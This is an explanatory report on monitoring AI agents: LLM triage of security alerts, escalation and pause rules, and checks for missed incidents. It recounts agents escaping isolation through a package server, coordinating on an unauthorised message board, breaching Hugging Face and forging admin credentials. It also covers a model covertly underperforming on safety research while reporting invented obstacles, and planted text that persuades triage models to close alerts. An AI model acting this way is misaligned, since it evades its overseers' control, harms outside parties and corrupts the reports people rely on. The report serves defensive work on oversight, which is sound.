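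The choice of model mattered more than the number of reviewers. With the same procedure, Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 at an F1 of 0.95, while four other open models scored between 0.10 and 0.78. Larger models did not always do better. Extra rounds made the weakest model worse, turning 33 correct verdicts into errors while correcting 18 wrong ones. Both sets of recordings come from the same family of datasets, so a company would have to test its own model on its own alerts.

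### What a model removes from the queue

Canale measured how many attacks disappear from the analysts' queue after a model triages it. This differs from counting wrongly closed alerts, because an attack with three alerts is still visible if the model closes two of them. The model received each alert from the simulated company, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as a person's role, usual hours and on-call status. It closed the alert if it answered "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

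In this test, the earlier stages had detected 39 attacks.

| Triage | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost, of 39 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| The same, with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Gemini 4, choosing its own searches | 9.3 | 9 |

The two models without extra limits or searches removed about 90% of the false positives, but also 31–44% of the attacks. Judging them only by the length of the queue would have suggested a great improvement, because that measure doesn't count the attacks they removed.

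The models never cited an event that was missing from the alert, and flash-lite gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts when Canale ran it again. These checks are useful, but a model can pass both and still consistently misjudge real records. Without background information, flash-lite kept even fewer attacks at the same number of false positives. Attackers can also get a model to close an alert by writing persuasive text into the records.

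Acting on the verdicts automatically contained attacks faster, but fewer of them. When the system cut off the affected account or machine immediately after a "malicious" verdict, the median time to contain an attack was 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. But the automatic system contained 17 attacks, compared with 32 under human review, and 2 of its 16 daily actions affected harmless activity.

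### Training a small model for the job

A company may prefer to train its own small model because it is fast and the logs stay in-house. Canale trained a model with four billion parameters on labelled alerts, then used reinforcement learning to reward good verdicts. This worked well when training had covered every type of attack in the test. The share of attack alerts that the model closed fell from 27% to 16%, while flash-lite closed 45% of the same alerts.

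The results changed when Canale left ten attack types out of training. After training on labelled examples alone, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts it received for the unseen attack types. After reinforcement learning, that share was higher in all six runs, ranging from 43% to 86%, and the model also closed more alerts for familiar attacks. A second pass through the labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, reduced the share for unseen types to 13%.

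The reward may explain this, since it favoured closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack. But this remains a hypothesis, because when Canale made the penalty for closing an attack five times as large, one run improved and another got slightly worse. The evidence is also narrower than six runs suggest, since 56 of the 83 alerts about unseen types concerned a single type, the use of emergency access when there was no emergency. A company that trains a triage model should still hold back some types of incident for testing, because a test on familiar types could have made reinforcement learning look like a clear success.

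### A policy that decides before the model

Canale's final design sends rare, severe alerts straight to analysts, along with any alert on a person or machine whose combined risk score is 0.9 or more. The language model triages the rest and can close an alert only if it outputs a confidence of at least 0.9.

Canale first ran this design with Gemini 4 on three simulated periods containing 209 attacks. The earlier stages detected 127 of them, and the policy sent 102 of those to analysts regardless of the model's output. The other 25 depended on the model, which filtered out none of them. The model cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and the full system found 61% of the attacks.

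The model lost none of the 25 attacks, which is encouraging, but a model that lost 11% of attacks on average would still lose none of 25 about one time in 20. On three new periods, with the design unchanged, the model lost four attacks and the system found 57% of all attacks.

Although no attacks were lost, in the first three periods the model wrongly closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack. Those attacks stayed visible because the system spreads risk between linked people and machines, so each attack had raised another alert that the model did not close. An incident that raises only one alert would not have this protection.

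No triage model can catch attacks that the earlier stages miss. The system found 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune the rules and 17% of other attacks.

The fixed limits on confidence and risk had a modest effect. Without them, the model would have lost four more attacks in the first three periods, with 2.5 fewer false positives a day. The alerts the model received mattered more. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks when it triaged alerts from a basic version of the earlier stages and 67% with the best version, at the same number of false positives.

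### What companies report

Companies that use such systems describe far better results, but the figures are self-reported. Databricks and Elastic, the two companies discussed below, also sell software for building these systems.

In *Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks*, Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino describe how their company triages low-severity alerts. Their first attempt put everything into one prompt, and the model escalated half the alerts. They replaced it with 17 agents, each handling one source of alerts. Fixed filters resolve between 30% and 95% of a source's alerts before any model processes them. The agents have triaged more than 18,000 alerts and escalated 3.2%. The company says the escalated alerts were about ten times as likely to be real as its medium- and high-severity alerts.

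Databricks also reports saving 6,500 hours of analysts' time in 30 days. Much of that seems to be time it would have taken to investigate low-severity alerts, since analysts had largely left those alerts uninvestigated. For them, even an imperfect model may be better than no review.

Databricks gives no figure for missed incidents. If only 0.5% of the roughly 17,400 alerts that the agents did not escalate were real, the agents would have missed 87 incidents. Analysts label the alerts that agents escalate, and the company uses those labels to tune the agents. The labels can teach an agent to escalate less, but they can't show which alerts it was wrong to close. Databricks plans to have analysts review closed alerts too, which would reveal those errors.

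Elastic reports that its agents' verdicts matched the analysts' reasons for closing cases 92% of the time, up from 60%, using the same model. When the rate was 60%, analysts had stopped reading the agents' summaries. The improvement came from giving the agents more background, including instructions for each detection rule, information about the user's job, and analysts' notes on similar cases from the previous 30 days. This fits Canale's finding that background information helps.

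The 92% agreement rate covers every kind of verdict, so it is a poor measure of missed attacks. If 48 of 50 cases were harmless, as in Elastic's example, a model that labeled every case harmless would score 96%. Analysts also see the model's verdict before choosing their own, and can now accept it and close the case with one click, so some of the agreement may be automation bias. The agents treat analysts' past decisions as correct, so if an analyst accepts a wrong closure, the agents could repeat the mistake in later cases.

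### What a model may close alone

The running example can help judge whether a model is accurate enough to close alerts alone. A session that only monitor A flags has a 1.6% chance of being a real incident, and a triager can close it if further evidence lowers that chance below 0.5%. In Canale's first test, Gemini 4 closed 36% of the alerts that showed it an attack and about 90% of the false positives. If it made errors at those rates here, a session it marked for closure would still have a 0.6% chance of being real, which is above the threshold, so the model should not close it alone. With AIDA's error rates the chance would be about 0.05%, but those rates come mostly from website scans.

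A model's confidence is a poor substitute for measured error rates. Canale's small models output a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because all their training examples used that number. The requirement of 0.9 confidence for closing an alert therefore never stopped them from closing one.

A company can also set a statistical limit on the harm from automatic closures. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) applies this to hospital monitors. With a 5% limit, its guarantee held in most development tests and all official tests, and the system silenced 1.5% of genuine alarms. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) warns that such guarantees can be weaker than they seem.

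This can happen when a team measures the wrong share. Suppose a company requires that no more than 5% of the alerts its model closes are real incidents. Only 3.85% of monitor A's alerts are real, so a model that closed all of them would meet the requirement but miss all 80 incidents. The limit has to apply to the share of real incidents that the model closes. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 5%, a team would need to test the model on at least 59 independent real incidents and find that it closed none of them. Few teams that monitor AI agents are likely to have that many, and past incidents may not resemble future ones.

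Until a company has such evidence, it would be reasonable to let a model close an alert alone only when all of these are true:

- A missed incident of this kind would do little harm, and people could undo it.
- A written permission that has not expired covers everything the investigation found, and a program has checked the match.
- The searches returned records from a log that the agent cannot edit, and no relevant log is missing.
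- No independent monitor has flagged the same activity.

A company should enforce these conditions in ordinary code that the model cannot change. For other alerts, the model can still gather records, suggest a verdict and rank the queue. If nobody has time to read an alert, it should stay marked as unread.

These conditions are strict enough that fixed filters could handle many of the alerts that meet them, as Databricks' filters already do. The conditions would also have prevented a model from closing OpenAI's 27 June alert once the model had found what the responders found, because permission to scan ports would not have covered the agents' use of the package server.

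## Who is told, how fast, and what is paused meanwhile

An accurate alert can reach the right people without changing anything. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders confirmed that the port sweep was real, but the evaluation kept running. An escalation rule specifies in advance who must act on an alert, how soon, and what happens to the agent until they do.

### The parts of an escalation rule

A complete rule has six parts:

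- a trigger, which is the behaviour or score that starts the process
- a recipient, identified by role, whom the system can reach at any hour
- a deadline for the recipient's decision
- an interim measure, which limits the agent until then
- the authority to stop the activity and to restart it
- a default for when nobody answers

The default is easy to leave out, because people writing a rule tend to imagine that somebody picks up the phone.

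A company with the two monitors from the running example might fill in the parts as follows. The deadlines are only illustrations.

| | Moderate | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One monitor flags a session and an automatic check does not clear it | Both monitors flag it, or the agent uses a permitted tool for a purpose nobody authorised | The agent reaches a forbidden network, gains administrator rights or tampers with a monitor |
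| Recipient | A named reviewer | The security responder on call and the owner of the run | The same two people and a senior incident lead |
| Deadline | End of the day | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Interim measure | No new permissions for the agent | No network access | A program immediately freezes the run and similar ones |
| Who may stop it | The reviewer | Either recipient | Any recipient |
| Who may restart it | The reviewer | The responder | The incident lead |
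| If nobody answers | The alert stays open, marked unread | A program freezes the run and pages a second responder | The runs stay frozen and the page goes to the next senior person |

The high level needs a lot of staff. If the 100,000 sessions are one day's traffic, both monitors flag 68 of them. Responders who took the full 30 minutes on each would spend 34 hours a day on them, so at least two would have to be on call at all times.

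The moderate level has a weaker default because it has far more alerts. The automatic check from the running example would leave about 335 sessions a day that only one monitor flagged, nearly 300 of them harmless. If unread alerts led to a freeze, a team that can handle 100 false positives a day would freeze nearly 200 harmless sessions daily just because it had run out of time.

At the critical level, the program acts before anyone has read the alert. On 11 July, a Hugging Face server disclosed internal data to an agent at 04:38, and working credentials for the company's production systems were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. A responder who met a 30-minute deadline could still have been too late to keep those credentials from the other agents.

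MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in December the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged organisations to arrange authorization in advance. CISA was concerned with intruders who use AI, but a laboratory whose own agents could misbehave has the same reason to decide beforehand who may stop what.

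### What OpenAI had in force in August

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI lists its new response measures under the heading "Changes made", although it was still developing several of them:

| Part of the rule | In force in August 2026 | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Alerts from chain-of-thought monitors, the most severe of which include violations of a critical security boundary | Severity levels that specify which behaviours require escalation and what response each calls for |
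| Recipient | Security and research staff, with a round-the-clock page for the most severe alerts | A more specific list of the teams that must take part |
| Deadline | A goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes, then 30 minutes for paged staff to rule out a real problem | – |
| Interim measure | An expected pause if they cannot rule it out | Tools that halt evaluations by workload, agent or type of evaluation |
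| Authority | Paged responders may end the experiments | Decision rights for pausing runs, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a restart |
| If nobody answers | – | Automatic termination of evaluations after a short period |

The blank in the last row is the most serious gap, because in August the agents would apparently have kept running if nobody had answered the page.

The first half-hour begins when a monitor surfaces the activity and the second when staff receive the page, so an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone met both targets. OpenAI gives no shorter target for pages.

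On 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. If they had had a quick way to freeze the agents, even a pause within an hour of the alert would have come an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 stored secrets. OpenAI did not fully block new launches of the evaluation until the next day, which is presumably why it wants better tools for halting runs.

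The wording of the August rule allows for hesitation. Responders "have the option" to end an experiment, and the safety, security and research teams are "expected" to pause it. OpenAI does not say who decides when the security team wants to stop a run and the research team wants to finish it. The planned decision rights should settle that if they assign each decision to one role.

OpenAI describes its plan for automatic termination as applying to evaluations, but the first message board appeared during training. For training runs, OpenAI lists separate thresholds that determine whether staff contain the behaviour immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next one. Waiting for the next run is risky if the current run rewards the behaviour, because the model will keep learning it.

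### Who has to prove what

Under OpenAI's rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless somebody shows within half an hour that nothing is wrong. Without a pause rule, agents normally keep running until somebody confirms a problem. The rule therefore makes a difference only when the evidence is still inconclusive after half an hour, but that could happen often when records are incomplete.

In the running example, a session that only monitor A flags has a 1.6% chance of being a real incident, and a suspicious result from the check raises that to 13%. The session is still probably harmless, so a responder who needed proof of an incident would let it continue, but one who had to rule out an incident first would pause it.

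If nobody can find the log that would settle the matter, the agent keeps running under the first arrangement but stops under the second. Under the second arrangement, an agent therefore couldn't rely on falsifying or deleting its records to keep running while responders are unsure.

OpenAI wants staff to determine "conclusively" that an alert is a false positive, but does not say what probability that requires. In the running example, a clean check lowers the probability that the alert is real from 1.6% to 0.18%. That is below the 0.5% threshold for closing an alert, but few people would call it conclusive. If staff took the word literally, they would have to pause a run for almost every severe alert. Staff who paused harmless runs every night would probably start accepting weaker proof without telling anyone, so it would be better to state a threshold and change it openly.

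### When the alert is accurate and somebody tolerates it

The pause rule helps less with an alert like the one on 27 June, because "false positive" could include real activity that staff find acceptable. A stricter definition would have required a pause, but the responders would still have had to decide whether a message board connecting supposedly isolated agents was acceptable.

The trigger therefore has to specify the forbidden behaviour. OpenAI's planned triggers include attempts to bypass a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. The June responders had found evidence of both, so a rule with those triggers would have required them to escalate even if they were sure the behaviour would cause no harm.

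A good trigger describes something a responder can observe, such as "agents in separate runs exchange messages through a service that nobody provided for that purpose". A responder can check this in a few minutes. "Agents coordinate maliciously" is a poor trigger because it requires a judgement about motive, which the June responders could not make.

Some unauthorised communication is trivial, so the trigger also needs severity levels. The first note on the board, on 12 May, was only a request for a missing file. By the morning of 26 June, agents were posting the exact syntax for making the server forward requests to places they could not reach themselves. The file request might be a moderate alert in the matrix above, but the syntax posts should be at least high because they give other agents a way past a restriction.

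US government agencies have since published a definition that would help. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), a voluntary guide from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The guide defines a *control incident* as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The policies can be explicit or implicit, so a responder need not find a written ban on message boards. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

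Under this definition, the June activity was a control incident or, on the most generous reading of "significant", a near-miss. Classifying it did not require foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The agencies treat those actions as instructed. This is a reasonable way to sort incidents afterwards, but when an alert arrives, it may not be clear why the agent acted. An agent copying passwords needs to be stopped in either case, so the decision to pause it should not wait for the classification.

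Someone must still be able to let a violation continue, because stopping everything that breaks a rule would sometimes do more harm than good. But that person should have a wider view than the responder on call, and should record the decision. If the June responders had needed approval from the leaders responsible for incident response, those leaders would have known about the message board when OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

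### What a needless pause costs

The calculation for escalating an alert also applies to pausing an agent. If only monitor A flags a session, the chance of a real problem is 1.6%, so a pause is justified only if the harm it could prevent is more than about 62 times the work it could waste. If both monitors flag the session, the chance is 71%, and the harm only has to be a little over 0.4 times the wasted work. A company can therefore pause sessions almost routinely when both monitors flag them, but when only monitor A does, it needs either a serious potential harm or a pause that would waste very little work.

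The total amount of lost work depends on the same choice. With pauses of 30 minutes on one day's traffic:

| Sessions paused | Real incidents interrupted | Harmless sessions paused | Harmless work lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by both monitors | 48 | 20 | 10 hours |
| Flagged by at least one | 92 | 2,977 | about 1,490 hours |

The broader rule interrupts 44 more incidents, losing about 34 hours of agents' work for each. That may be acceptable for agents that tidy up documentation, but it would be much harder to accept if pausing each agent held up a training run on thousands of chips. Some pauses also cause damage, such as when an agent stops halfway through moving a database.

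In May 2026, CISA, NSA and their counterparts in four allied countries advised organisations adopting AI agents to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by TinyFish). This is a sound general priority, but it doesn't help a responder choose between several measures.

### Limiting an agent without stopping everything

The smallest measure is to hold a single action. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs, then blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs it tested. The agent can continue with everything else, so holding an action by mistake disrupts little. But the second model reviews only calls that need elevated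 permissions, so it would have missed agents' posts on the first message board, which they made with permissions they already had.

An agent whose network access is cut can continue any work it can do locally. But the cut has to include internal services, because the agents in July got out through the package server. Cutting off that server too would have stopped any task that needed new software.

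Freezing one run stops the agent and preserves its memory and files for investigators, if the system keeps them. Other agents can continue, and about 1,200 agents had used the July message board. Anything the frozen agent set up elsewhere also stays in place. On Hugging Face's servers, agents had installed a script that collected new commands from a public dataset every five seconds. Freezing the agent that installed the script would not have removed it, and another agent could have kept issuing commands.

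ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's workshop doubted that isolating one machine is enough to contain an agent with access to many connected services. They wanted more focus on revoking credentials and on containment based on what an agent is authorised to use. A company would then cut off the agent's account everywhere at once. This works poorly when many agents share one login, as they did at OpenAI, because revoking it stops them all.

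Revoking credentials can also fail if the agent can make new ones. On 19 July, agents recovered the key that the package server used to sign its access tokens, and could then create administrator credentials whenever they needed them. Cancelling one token would not have shut the agents out unless responders also replaced the key.

The broadest measure is to stop a whole class of runs. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of research models involved, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and inference with the model that had driven the attack and with models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been getting little traffic. To stop every run in a class, a company needs a list of everything in the class, which is hard to compile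 during an emergency.

Poor records tend to make pauses broader. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that cannot determine how far an incident has spread may suspend an entire system unnecessarily. A company that logs which agents used which services could freeze just 20 agents, while one without such logs might have to freeze 2,000. Better monitoring therefore reduces unnecessary disruption as well as missed incidents.

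Organisations can decide much of this in advance. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends building a decision tree for containment before an incident. It should establish what staff can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. For a critical alert, organisations could build the answers into the program that freezes the runs.

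### The October 2026 practices

The guide by NIST, NSA and CISA lists ten practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It recommends a written policy that states the intended response to each defined scenario, infrastructure to enforce that policy automatically, and a mechanism for quickly blocking or terminating agents. It also recommends scoring the severity of incidents and near-misses and running drills. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now each organisation has to make its own scale.

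The guide goes further on response than the rules OpenAI had in force in August. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it calls for automatic shutdown of the affected agents' runs and a pause for similar agents. Investigators should then check whether the similar agents were involved or had the same failure of controls. At OpenAI, people still had to decide on both the shutdown and the pause. The summary gives no deadline in minutes for any of the ten practices, whereas OpenAI has committed to specific ones.

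According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the shutdown policies should also cover controls and monitors that fail or are tampered with. Rules triggered by an alert miss this case because a failed monitor doesn't send one. In the running example, an agent could continue under monitor A alone while B was offline for a few minutes, but the policy would set a time limit and specify which kinds of work must stop at once.

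The agencies want people to verify the key facts of an incident and to cross-check them with models from a different family. The METR and Redwood investigation used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts, including some from agents running on the same model. A model from another developer might have had different blind spots.

Before agents resume, senior leaders should be satisfied that the risk is acceptable, and staff should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. Staff should also check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. But a replay only tests a repair against the previous attack, and it would probably not have prevented the July breach. OpenAI had blocked the routes that agents used in June, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. On 8 July the agents got out through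 a different flaw, which nobody at OpenAI knew about. A company therefore also needs people or models to look for new routes before it restarts the agents.

Recovery is harder when the incident happened during training. The agencies recommend procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect later. Suppose a company penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a message board. The model might stop using message boards, or it might keep using them without mentioning them, which would make the behaviour harder to detect with the chain-of-thought monitor.

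### Telling people outside the company

Internal deadlines start only once somebody knows about an incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes three cases in which detecting, confirming or disclosing an incident took months. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and Anthropic says the incident went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system there. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had committed a breach in May.

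These delays have different causes. Faster paging would not have shortened the 72 days, because no alert had reached anyone. The delay in notifying Australia may include both slow detection and slow disclosure, and the total doesn't show how long each took. A company that wants to reduce such delays should record separately when the activity began, when a monitor or person noticed it, when staff understood it and when they told the people affected.

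Mitiga's piece also objects that the October practices are written for laboratories and offer little to the organisations that agents break into. It counts about 30 cases of unauthorised actions that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Mitiga benefits when companies buy protection, but the objection is partly fair. The practices do ask laboratories to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. They also recommend a channel for outsiders, including victims, to report incidents.

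Notifying governments is partly a legal matter. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from an industry body, distinguishes formal reports to a designated authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Under the October practices, which keep this distinction, a company should first meet any legal duty to report, such as a duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to the AI centres at NIST and NSA.

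The same event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. When agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment with a company card may cause only a control incident. The October practices do not create a duty to report either kind, so a company has to find out which laws apply to it. A lawyer should therefore be told of a critical alert early, but the interim measure should not wait for legal advice.

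National Law Review expects courts and others to use the voluntary practices to judge whether a company acted reasonably. It also advises having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects them. That could conflict with sharing transcripts quickly, so a company would do well to agree beforehand on what it can release within hours, such as the addresses its agents contacted and the credentials they obtained. OpenAI told Hugging Face about exposed credentials on 20 July, and Hugging Face's reply helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the attackers.

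## Checking whether triage misses real incidents

Escalation rules can't help with a real incident if somebody has already closed the alert. Usually nobody looks at a closed alert again, so the mistake stays in the team's records as a success.

Alert counts are hard to interpret. Suppose a team escalates 200 alerts in May and 100 in June. It may have fixed a bad rule, its triagers may have started dismissing real incidents, or a monitor may have stopped working halfway through June. To tell which happened, the team has to look for missed incidents.

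### Re-examining a random sample of closed alerts

The most direct check is to investigate some closed alerts again:

1. Each week, a program draws closures at random, including those made by filters and models.
2. The program hides the earlier verdicts and mixes the cases with new alerts, so that reviewers can't tell which ones somebody has already closed.
3. A reviewer who did not handle the alert investigates it, with more time than the first triager had and, if possible, different records.
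4. The reviewer marks the case as real, harmless or undetermined.
5. For each real incident, the team finds out why somebody closed it and searches the other closures for the same reason.

If a random sample of n closures contains no real incidents, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. (The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the miss rate at which a sample of that size would contain no real incidents only 5% of the time.) For example, if a sample of 300 contains none, the miss rate could be as high as about 1%, or about 100 real incidents among 10,000 closures.

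That can be a large share of all the real incidents. Suppose the same team escalated 50 real incidents over the period in which it closed the 10,000 alerts:

| Closures re-examined, with no misses found | Highest plausible miss rate | Missed incidents among 10,000 closures | Lowest plausible recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 33% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 | 50% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 20 | 71% |

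A team could check 300 closures, find no mistakes, and still be missing two thirds of its incidents. Undetermined cases weaken the result further, because if reviewers cannot settle 30 of the 300, up to 10% of the sampled closures could have been wrong.

In the running example, the automatic check clears about 2,666 of the 3,001 sessions that only one monitor flagged, and about four of the cleared sessions are real incidents. A random sample of 300 of the day's cleared sessions would contain no real incident about 60% of the time. If the team reviewed a sample of this size every day for a week, the chance of finding none would fall to about 3%, provided the reviewers recognised any real incidents in the samples.

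A simple random sample also contains few cases of any rare kind. If 500 of the 10,000 closures concern cyber evaluations, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if none of those 15 is a missed incident, the miss rate for cyber evaluations could still be as high as 18%. If the team instead draws 150 closures from the cyber evaluations and 150 from the rest, and again finds no misses, the upper limit for cyber evaluations falls to about 2%, while the limit for the rest doubles to about 2%. The team then has to weight the two results by group size before combining them.

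Sampling works best for problems that are fairly common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 real transcripts and found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset. A sample of 300 SWE-chat sessions would contain about six with severe cases.

Sampling is a poor way to catch a particular incident. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed only 0.2% of some of its internal traffic, and that this traffic included the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. At that rate, an incident confined to one session has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching a reviewer.

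### Sampling what no monitor flagged

A team can miss incidents that never raise an alert, as well as those behind alerts it has closed. OpenAI now sends a more thorough model a random 5% of the traffic that its lightest monitors don't flag, because it is still finding out whether those monitors recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company's most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents go straight to the more thorough review.

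In the running example, neither monitor flags 96,931 sessions a day, and eight of these are real incidents. A 5% sample would be about 4,850 sessions a day, too many for people to read, and would include at least one real incident about one day in three. Over a month, it would include about 12 of the 240 missed incidents, which is enough to reveal a pattern if the model detects them.

But a model that re-examines old cases can also raise false alarms, which then need triage themselves. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. They also raised about three false alarms for every two real catches. Real incidents should be much rarer among closed alerts, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of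 what the model flags.

Thorough re-examination can also be expensive. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), Hall and Thompson put METR's spending on AI analysis of the Hugging Face attack at roughly $400,000. That is about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, though the money also paid for other analyses. Some of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

Even careful reviewers can miss an incident that no single record reveals. OpenAI researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. The company's monitors had not flagged this behaviour as misalignment, and in most sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do poor work. A reviewer who re-read one of these sessions could reasonably have concluded that the task was just difficult. The underperformance became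 measurable when the company compared otherwise matched tasks, as thezvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work.

### Inserting known incidents

When the team inserts a test incident, it knows the right answer in advance. The test should start with activity, such as an agent in a sealed environment trying to reach a forbidden address that the testers control, because starting with a ready-made alert skips the monitors. In the running example, the monitors flag 92 of the 100 real incidents and the automatic check keeps about 88. The team would measure recall as 88% if it inserted activity, but as 95% if it inserted alerts, because it would leave out the incidents that the monitors miss.

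A workable procedure is:

1. Someone outside the triage team designs the incidents and writes down what each monitor and triager should do.
2. The designer also prepares harmless lookalikes, so that triagers can't do well by escalating everything unusual.
3. A program inserts both at random times, including nights and weekends.
4. A test controller who knows the schedule stops the exercise before anyone shuts down real work or contacts another company.
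5. The team traces each missed incident to the stage that lost it.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If triage escalates 18 of 20 test incidents, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 68–99%. Finding 90 of 100 would narrow it to about 82–95%. These intervals apply only to incidents like those in the test, and 20 near-copies of one port sweep are closer to a single test than to 20.

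Reviewers may also recognise the tests. If every test incident uses a new account on a quiet machine, reviewers will learn to escalate new accounts on quiet machines. The team can check for this by asking reviewers afterwards which recent cases they thought were tests. If they guess much better than chance, their measured recall is probably higher than their recall on real incidents. Frequent tests may also keep reviewers more attentive, as bursts of common targets did in the visual-search experiments, so recall could drop when the tests stop.

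Models can recognise tests too, and the effect on their behaviour is hard to predict. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about what a test required. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which was the opposite of what the company had expected. Models that scored better in the test still tended to behave better in real use. These results concern the agents that monitors watch, but a language model that triages alerts could also notice that test data is artificial. A test may therefore be more reliable for comparing two versions of a triage system than for estimating how many real incidents either one would miss.

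A monitor can get a perfect score because the test was easy. One of OpenAI's monitors scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI itself cautioned that the test is easier than real deployment in several respects.

OpenAI tries to widen its range of cases with auditor agents, which change a model's task and surroundings and adjust their next attempt based on what it does. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacements for lost records. Such cases are probably harder to recognise than scripted ones because a model produced the behaviour, but they come only from situations that an auditor created.

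Outside testers may find faults that a company assumes are absent when it runs its own tests. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the version of OpenAI's internal monitoring that preceded its expansion. They found that about 10% of the coding traffic that OpenAI should have monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed. In March, OpenAI had reported coverage above 99.9% for its coding agents. David Rein of METR tested part of Anthropic's monitoring and found that an error had left calls to subagents (agents that another agent starts) unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the error within 24 hours.

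monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims. One claim is that monitors cover every internal deployment, and another is that they would detect an agent that had escaped control. An independent evaluator has less reason to design a test that the company will pass.

### Replaying past incidents

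A replay runs the current triage system on the records of an old incident. The records have to show when each log entry arrived, so that the replay uses only what triagers could have seen at that moment. The team also has to choose which incidents to hold out before tuning the system, and keep all alerts from one incident in the same group. If half of the 1,101 alerts from the largest attack at the US supercomputing centre had been used for tuning, a good result on the other half would have shown mostly that the system was tuned to that attack.

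Holding out whole types of incident is a harder test, and recall fell sharply when Canale tried it on the simulated company. Once a team changes its system in response to a held-out case, that case should count as tuning data. The team should also replay uneventful days from the same workloads, since a system that escalates everything will catch every old incident.

Few organisations have enough incidents to test triage well on ones it wasn't tuned on. If a team has 12 incidents, tunes triage on eight and catches all four of the others, its true recall on similar incidents could still be below 50%.

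Tuning can also favour one model over another. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those built on two related models, but acknowledged that part of the advantage came from instructions it had optimised for Sol. Its published account gives no detection rates. OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have caught the Hugging Face breach also comes from a replay, and nobody outside the company has published a validation of it.

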